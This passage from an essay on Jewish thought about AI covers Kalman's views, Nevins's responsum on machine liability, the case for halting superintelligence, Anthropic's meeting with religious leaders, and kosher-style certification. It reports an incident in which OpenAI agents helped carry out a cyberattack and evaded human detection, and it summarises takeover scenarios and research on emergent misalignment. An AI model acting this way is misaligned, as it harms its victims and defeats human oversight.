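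Kalman had conceded part of Lightstone's point in 2024 by admitting that picturing AI as a child has its own heresy. He accepted that risk because he thinks AI requires a radical rethinking of Jewish theology, and he seems content for others to try different pictures. In a post after the Pope's encyclical, he wrote that Judaism's small size and lack of central authority allow "lots of little experiments with AI theology" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *14 mostly Jewish thoughts on the Pope's AI Encyclical*, 2026).

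### The Nevins responsum

Jewish law offers another way to think about responsibility, one that requires no theory of what AI is like. In June 2019 the law committee of the Conservative movement, a large Jewish denomination that treats the law as binding but open to change, voted 18 to 0 for a responsum by Rabbi Daniel Nevins, *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019). Nevins asks who is liable for what a machine does on someone's behalf.

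He begins with agency. The Talmud treats a person's agent as equivalent to that person, so people can buy, marry or divorce through someone else. But this rule doesn't cover wrongdoing. If one man tells another to fetch an ox from a neighbor's barn, and the second man steals it, the thief can't plead that he was following orders, because he should have listened to God instead.

That rule might clear a machine's owner, so its exceptions matter. In the Talmud, a courtyard can acquire ownerless property for its owner when the property lands inside it, but the property may turn out to belong to somebody else. One sage, Ravina, says an agent takes the blame only if the law binds the agent too, while another, Rav Sama, says the agent must have been able to refuse. A courtyard fails both tests, and Nevins compares whipping a self-driving car for "murdering" a pedestrian to punishing a courtyard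 for stealing a goat. He thought the AI of 2019 failed both tests as well, so liability stays with a person.

These tests define maturity, which Kalman's picture does not. Nevins takes the Talmud to mean that responsibility moves to an agent who can refuse the task and can pay for the wrong. Chatbots now regularly refuse requests, so Rav Sama's test of whether an agent can refuse is less decisive than it was, although a refusal that a company trained into a model may not be a free choice. But a chatbot still has no money of its own and no legal obligations.

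Nevins also cites a rabbinic text about a man whose sheep graze in someone else's field. The man is exempt if he entrusted them to his son, agent or servant, but must pay if he entrusted them to a minor. Nevins uses this to distinguish agents who can judge for themselves from those who can't. The text also removes the worry that, on Kalman's position, giving an AI a degree of personhood would reduce its maker's liability. The minor is a person, and the adult who put him in charge of the sheep must still pay. The man's liability, however, comes from owning the sheep rather than from being a parent.

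The law of damages is less reassuring. In a 2018 article, the Israeli rabbis Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka argued that passengers in a self-driving car should not be liable for accidents they couldn't anticipate. They relied on the medieval commentator Nahmanides, who compared an animal yoked to a plow to a tool in a craftsman's hand, but said that a loaded donkey walks of its own accord. By this logic, the more independent a machine is, the less its user owes. Nevins quotes Aharon Lichtenstein, a leading Orthodox rabbi, who warned near the end of his life that a brilliant thief could exploit the rules on indirect damage to commit a perfect crime, and who wanted rabbis to close the gap. Kalman fears this evasion of responsibility, which can happen even when nobody mistakes the machine for a god.

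Nevins asks whether AI should be treated like the Bible's goring ox, but does not settle the question. The owner of an ox that gores unexpectedly pays half the damage, and once the animal is known to gore, he pays in full. The ox is a better guide than the child for a technology that is becoming more powerful, because a similar rule for AI would increase a developer's liability with each known failure, while a parent's responsibility shrinks as the child grows.

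The responsum rules that only humans may make life-and-death decisions. People must oversee AI systems and approve any lethal action, whether in war, medicine or transportation. Nevins makes an exception where waiting for a human would endanger life, as it nearly always would in a car crash. Humans then have to make the judgment earlier, when they design the car, and he drafts an order of priorities for them that is more specific than anything Kalman offers engineers. The car should first try to avoid endangering anyone, then sacrifice property to spare people, and protect its own occupants if a death is unavoidable.

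Kalman's handbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Jewish Thought* (2024) lists Nevins's responsum in its bibliography, yet suggests that asking about moral agency in Jewish law "may not be particularly fruitful". The cases of the courtyard and the sheep suggest that it can be. But Nevins also finds that the law is not enough. After showing how indirect causation could excuse almost everyone, he turns to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that greater technological power brings greater moral responsibility, including toward future generations. This moral principle comes from outside the legal sources and is close to Kalman's duty of care.

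Nevins and Kalman agree that a machine's independence must not become an excuse for the people behind it. But Nevins, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a short summary on his website, says that the boundary between human and artificial life must be maintained, whereas Kalman is willing to blur it. Neither has worked out which human is responsible. Nevins lists the designer, the manufacturer, the vendor and the user, and suggests that they might share liability. His sources mostly deal with what happens after harm has been done, such as when someone's field has been eaten or someone has been hurt. In Kalman's comparison of AI to a child, the parent has responsibilities before any harm occurs, and would have them even if none ever did.

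## Catastrophic risk, religious communities and secular AI safety

The duty of care Kalman describes falls on developers, and few Jews build AI models. In a 2025 op-ed for J. Weekly, he asks what everyone else should do. He thinks they already have reason enough to act, because AI tools give individuals a new way to hurt others from a distance and little exists to stop them. In his view, this holds even for readers who doubt that artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people) or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) threatens human existence.

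His other reason is the speed of AI. He writes that people took at least a century to adopt mechanical clocks widely, and that almost a decade passed after the iPhone's launch before half of American adults had a smartphone. AI can go from a theoretical breakthrough to a product in weeks. The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 convinced him that governments won't even try to slow it down, since each regards AI as part of its national security and is reluctant to hold back alone.

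Kalman gives no probability of catastrophe. On the Shalom Hartman Institute podcast that October, he said that nobody knew where AI would be even three years later, and that predictions ranged from roughly the existing technology to "everyone on earth being dead". He did not offer his own prediction, but said that the uncertainty helps technology companies because it keeps everyone else from picturing what is coming.

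Leaving out a probability of extinction is sensible in an op-ed meant partly for skeptics, who can accept the argument about misuse and ignore the rest. But someone who puts that probability at one in a thousand should probably act differently from someone who puts it at one in three. The first might be content with rules for classrooms, while the second would want to stop the companies. The arguments about misuse and speed give Jews a reason to do something about AI, but they don't establish how much Jews should give up for it.

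### What Kalman means by "human alignment"

Kalman writes in the op-ed that quoting the Talmud will not get a global project regulated when secular arguments have hardly done so. He puts his hopes in Jewish communities instead, because he thinks nobody can regulate technology well while ignoring what communities want. He argues that people are so used to thinking of technology as inevitable that they have forgotten how to ask whether a product suits the society they want to live in.

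That question then falls to policy experts, who can write rules only where the values are already clear, such as those against encouraging self-harm or violating privacy. They are much less able to settle how people should feel about romances with robots or an internet full of machine-made nonsense. Kalman wants religious communities to work through such questions before rules are written. He calls this "human alignment", in which people first determine what matters to them and then try to keep fast-moving technology from straying too far from it.

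His most concrete example is a rule he proposed to Kurtzer that a human should write every word of a sermon, though rabbis could still use AI for research. Kalman thinks AI writes sermons quite well, but he wants congregants to have one place where they can be sure they are hearing from another person. He expects that to matter more as machines take over other kinds of writing. He also advises institutions to discuss AI among themselves, because colleagues often don't realize how much they disagree about it until they are in a room together.

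*The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) describes a more ambitious effort from January 2026, when a group of Haredi, or strictly Orthodox, rabbis in Lakewood, New Jersey, planned a communal fast and discussed how to get AI out of schools and homes. They wanted to protect *ameilut*, the toil of studying Torah. But no central body could make their decision binding, and other Haredi groups mocked the attempted ban and argued that AI has kosher uses. Louis Keene, a reporter at the Forward, told Byron that a rabbi's strictness makes no difference if nobody follows the rules.

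The rabbis issued instructions, whereas Kalman would prefer a congregation to discuss the matter, which might win more compliance. But even a perfectly observed ban would affect only the community's own phones and classrooms. A community's values have to become law to bind developers. Kalman's closest example is software that digitally undresses people in photographs. He told Kurtzer that nearly everyone thinks it is bad and that many places are legislating against it. But people agreed about that almost at once, without long discussion in synagogues. Kalman has not yet shown that communities can turn a vaguer anxiety into a rule that a company must obey.

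### Kalman and the case for a halt

Secular AI safety includes researchers at AI companies and people who want to shut down much of what those companies do. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, belongs to the second group. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that because developers grow an AI through training rather than design it piece by piece, they can't choose its aims precisely. They also argue that a machine much smarter than people, with even somewhat different aims, would have both a reason and the means to push humanity aside. They want governments to agree to a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

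Kalman mentioned the book to Kurtzer about two weeks after it came out, but he did not engage with its argument. When Kurtzer said that nobody had explained to him how everyone would die, Kalman replied that the people who have a mechanism in mind keep quiet "because they know the AIs are listening". But several chapters of the book describe one such scenario.

Soares considers extinction the most important risk, and most other harms small by comparison. Kalman told Kurtzer that his primary concern is dehumanization, which also recurs in his case for AI personhood. This difference affects how much room for error each sees. Kalman's trial-and-error approach works for a synagogue, which can revise a bad policy on sermons after a year, but Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity would get no second chance if a superintelligence turned out to be hostile.

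They also disagree about the importance of technical work. Soares thinks it is premature to argue over whose values a superintelligence should have, because engineers are far from being able to give it any chosen set. Kalman worries that technical success will be of little use to people who have not decided what they want. Both could be right, since a community with clear values would still need engineers who could build them into a machine, or a law that stopped anyone from trying until engineers could.

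Kalman takes comfort from one technical result. Researchers found that training a model on one kind of bad data could make it go wrong in many other ways, writing poor code and becoming misogynistic, racist and antisemitic. He infers that the models contain something like a general idea of the good, so developers who push a model toward it will reduce its antisemitism even if they never think about Jews. He may be right, but the result also means that a narrow fault in training can spread through a model's whole behavior, which Soares would probably find alarming.

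The two positions are closest on public consent. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published Kalman's essay on personhood a year earlier, issued a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Under the second condition, the religious communities Kalman writes about would have a say in the decision. His op-ed, however, does not ask for a prohibition. Soares relies on a treaty that governments would have to enforce, whereas Kalman thinks national rivalry rules out even a voluntary slowdown.

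In *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence*, Hollander (2026), a rabbi, argues that Jews should campaign for AI regulation. He complains that Jewish discussions of AI are mostly about what it means to be human or how institutions can use the tools. He considers those discussions worthwhile but thinks they neglect safety. His main evidence is a July 2026 incident in which 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents helped plan and carry out a cyberattack on the software company Hugging Face and took steps to avoid human detection.

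That incident exposes a weakness in the op-ed. Kalman had based his argument on the danger of bad actors using AI, which anyone could accept, and had let readers set aside the possibility of machines escaping control. By late 2026 he could no longer assume that this possibility was too speculative for a general audience. Hollander also points out that politicians such as Senator Bernie Sanders are calling for laws to slow AI development, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, both Jewish, have asked governments to respond to the risk of losing control. Political action now looks less hopeless than it did to Kalman after the Paris summit.

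Kalman had noticed part of this change himself. In the introduction to his podcast's second season, excerpted in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Belief in the Future Podcast with DZ Kalman on Religion & Tech* (2026), he says that AI safety advocates have shouted about the dangers for years but have only recently understood that they need religious communities in their coalitions if they want to change the culture or pass laws. Religious leaders still have moral authority, and congregations are places where people talk seriously about how to live. He says he has been in "so many rooms" where everyone took this for granted. His experience is not a fair sample, since people who invite a scholar of religion and technology to a meeting are likely to think religion matters. But the Future of Life Institute now has a faith liaison for the United States, which suggests that the change he describes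 is real.

A coalition that wants votes for a particular law may not want to wait while its members work out their values, and some members may reach conclusions it opposes. Mordechai Lightstone warns against making an idol of AI but considers himself an advocate for the technology. Mois Navon, who has written on machine consciousness, does not share the most frightening predictions about AI agents.

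### Anthropic's gathering in San Francisco

In the op-ed, Kalman told readers not to expect Jewish thought to sway AI development directly. About a year later, Anthropic invited him to San Francisco. According to Jewish Insider, he wrote afterward that he had arrived with a good deal of skepticism and left hopeful. He declined to tell the outlet much about the April meeting because Anthropic had held it under a promise of privacy. In a passage from his newsletter quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Faith in Anthropic*, he describes a revolution "glimmering before us". Technology companies that used to dismiss religious thought as "niche and divisive" would come to value it for what it can teach them about human beings.

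In ynet's *אנשים יוצרים קשר רגשי עם הבינה המלאכותית, אבל ה–AI לא חי* (2026), Navon gives a fuller account of what must be the same meeting. Twenty scholars and thinkers from several religions met for two days, starting on April 25. Anthropic had sent each of them its constitution, the document it uses to shape the behavior of its Claude models, and asked for their responses. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, told them that researchers had located patterns inside Claude corresponding to states such as love, shame and anger, and the staff demonstrated how to turn these up and down. Navon told the company that if its people believed Claude was human, they were in effect employing slaves. He himself thinks Claude is a machine with no subjective experience.

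So the guests could be blunt, and they had a real document to criticize. This makes Kalman's hope more reasonable than it would be after a reception with speeches. It also complicates his claim to Kurtzer that people can do little about a technology once it is on sale. Claude was already on sale, but Anthropic keeps training new versions and can revise the constitution each time, so the pace that Kalman found so discouraging also gives outsiders repeated chances to be heard. Still, in the newsletter his hope is about how Silicon Valley regards religion. He names no decision that the guests changed, and the promise of privacy makes it hard for anyone else to look for one.

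Kalman's hopeful remarks were about Anthropic's meeting, not the separate Faith-AI Covenant, which held its first roundtable in New York that spring. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organized the roundtable, which brought together religious leaders and representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* reports that the organizers eventually want a set of norms that companies will abide by and plan further meetings in cities including Beijing and Nairobi. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who took part, said that religious communities "see priorities differently", which will make the norms hard to write.

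Critics suspect both efforts of ethics washing, in which a company associates itself with morally serious people to improve its reputation. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who attended one of Anthropic's earlier meetings in March, disagrees. "It's sincere, from what I can tell," he says in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. He argues that religious thinkers would quickly spot a pretense and that the company would struggle to recover from the backlash. But he also recalls some uncertainty at the meeting about what to do with all the advice. Brian Boyd, the Future of Life Institute's faith liaison, sees some public relations and some earnest questioning in the companies' outreach.

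The AI ethicist Carissa Véliz doubts it is worth trying to work out whether executives mean what they say. She would rather judge companies by their actions and the incentives in their business model. This seems the better test, and Green's defense does not meet it, because a sincere company can listen carefully and then do what its investors want.

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, has a different complaint. Baker told the Associated Press that discussions about making AI good assume companies will build these systems, when people need to ask whether to build them at all. Kalman should take this complaint seriously, since he objected in his op-ed to the public's belief that technology is inevitable. He wanted communities to ask whether to build a technology, but a meeting about how Claude should behave starts after the company has decided to build it.

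### The encyclical and small Jewish experiments

A month after the San Francisco meeting, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, in which he calls for AI to be "disarmed", meaning freed from the assumption that technical power gives anyone the right to govern. Kalman discussed the document with Green on his podcast, including whether it was likely to change the AI industry. In a written response excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center, Kalman calls for small experiments in AI policy as well as theology. He wants local religious leaders to "play with AI in both ideas and activities".

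Local experiments limit the damage from a mistake. If one synagogue adopts a foolish policy, its neighbors can learn from it, whereas an error in an encyclical reaches more than a billion Catholics. But a hundred congregations, each with its own policy, cannot jointly ask governments to restrain a technological arms race, as Pope Leo does.

Some people in AI safety think even the encyclical avoids the main issue. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, the discussion of *RTMH Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas on AI* includes a complaint that the encyclical doesn't address existential risk. One commenter notes that Leo, like Soares and Yudkowsky, describes AI systems as something developers cultivate more than build, and regrets that nothing else from their book made an impression. Local experiments are even less likely to address extinction, since no congregation can test a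 way of preventing it.

### Kosher supervision as a model

Jews have one institution, kosher supervision, that changes how large companies make their products. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Kalman (2026) discussed it as a model for certifying AI.

A food company that wants to sell to kosher consumers applies to a certifying agency, such as the Orthodox Union (OU), and discloses its ingredients and how its factory works. If the agency is satisfied, the two sign a contract, the agency sends inspectors, and the company pays for the supervision and prints the agency's symbol on the package. The agency can withdraw the symbol if the company breaks the rules. Shoppers who trust the symbol don't need to know anything about food chemistry.

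Most of the skill lies in working out how something forbidden might get in. Jewish Action, the OU's magazine, gives the example of a factory that makes both dairy candy and candy with no meat or dairy. If the factory recovers used sugar, milk could get into the dairy-free candy, so the inspector needs to watch that step. An OU coordinator describes a company with separate lines for kosher grain vinegar and non-kosher wine vinegar. The lines seemed unconnected until the coordinator learned that environmental regulations required the company to capture vapors. An AI certifier would need to be just as suspicious, examining how a company trains, tests and secures its models and looking for connections the company had missed.

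The company pays its certifier, which creates a conflict of interest. A strict agency may lose clients to a lenient one, and an inspector who finds a fault causes trouble for a customer.

Kosher agencies have the same conflict of interest, but the shoppers who buy certified food keep it in check. Companies pay for certification because the symbol increases sales. In *To Reach Health-Conscious Consumers, Brands Seek Out Data-Driven Kosher Certification*, Moshe Elefant, the chief operating officer of OU Kosher, claims an average increase of 20%, although his agency has an interest in the figure. An agency that approved forbidden food to please one company would risk losing shoppers' trust, which all its other clients are paying for. Shoppers also help with enforcement. Kosher Information Bureau's *December Update* (2025) warned that a brand of truffle cake carried the symbol of the agency EarthKosher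 without permission, and asked anyone who saw it on sale to email the location.

An AI certifier would have less protection than a kosher agency. A big kosher agency can afford to lose a client, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and a certifier that offended one of them might lose a large part of its income. Kosher shoppers also care about the rules for their own sake, while many buyers of AI would take a cheaper or more capable model without a symbol. A catastrophic failure would also hurt many people who never bought the product and so had no purchase to withhold. A careless certifier's reputation can suffer only after something has gone wrong, which in the worst case would be too late.

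Kosher-style certification suits smaller harms better than catastrophic risks. If a certified chatbot encouraged a teenager to self-harm, parents and schools could stop trusting the symbol and switch to another product, much as kosher shoppers would. For catastrophic risk, the certifier would need income that the developer could not cut off, perhaps from a common fund that all developers had to pay into. Someone other than the developer would also have to choose the certifier.
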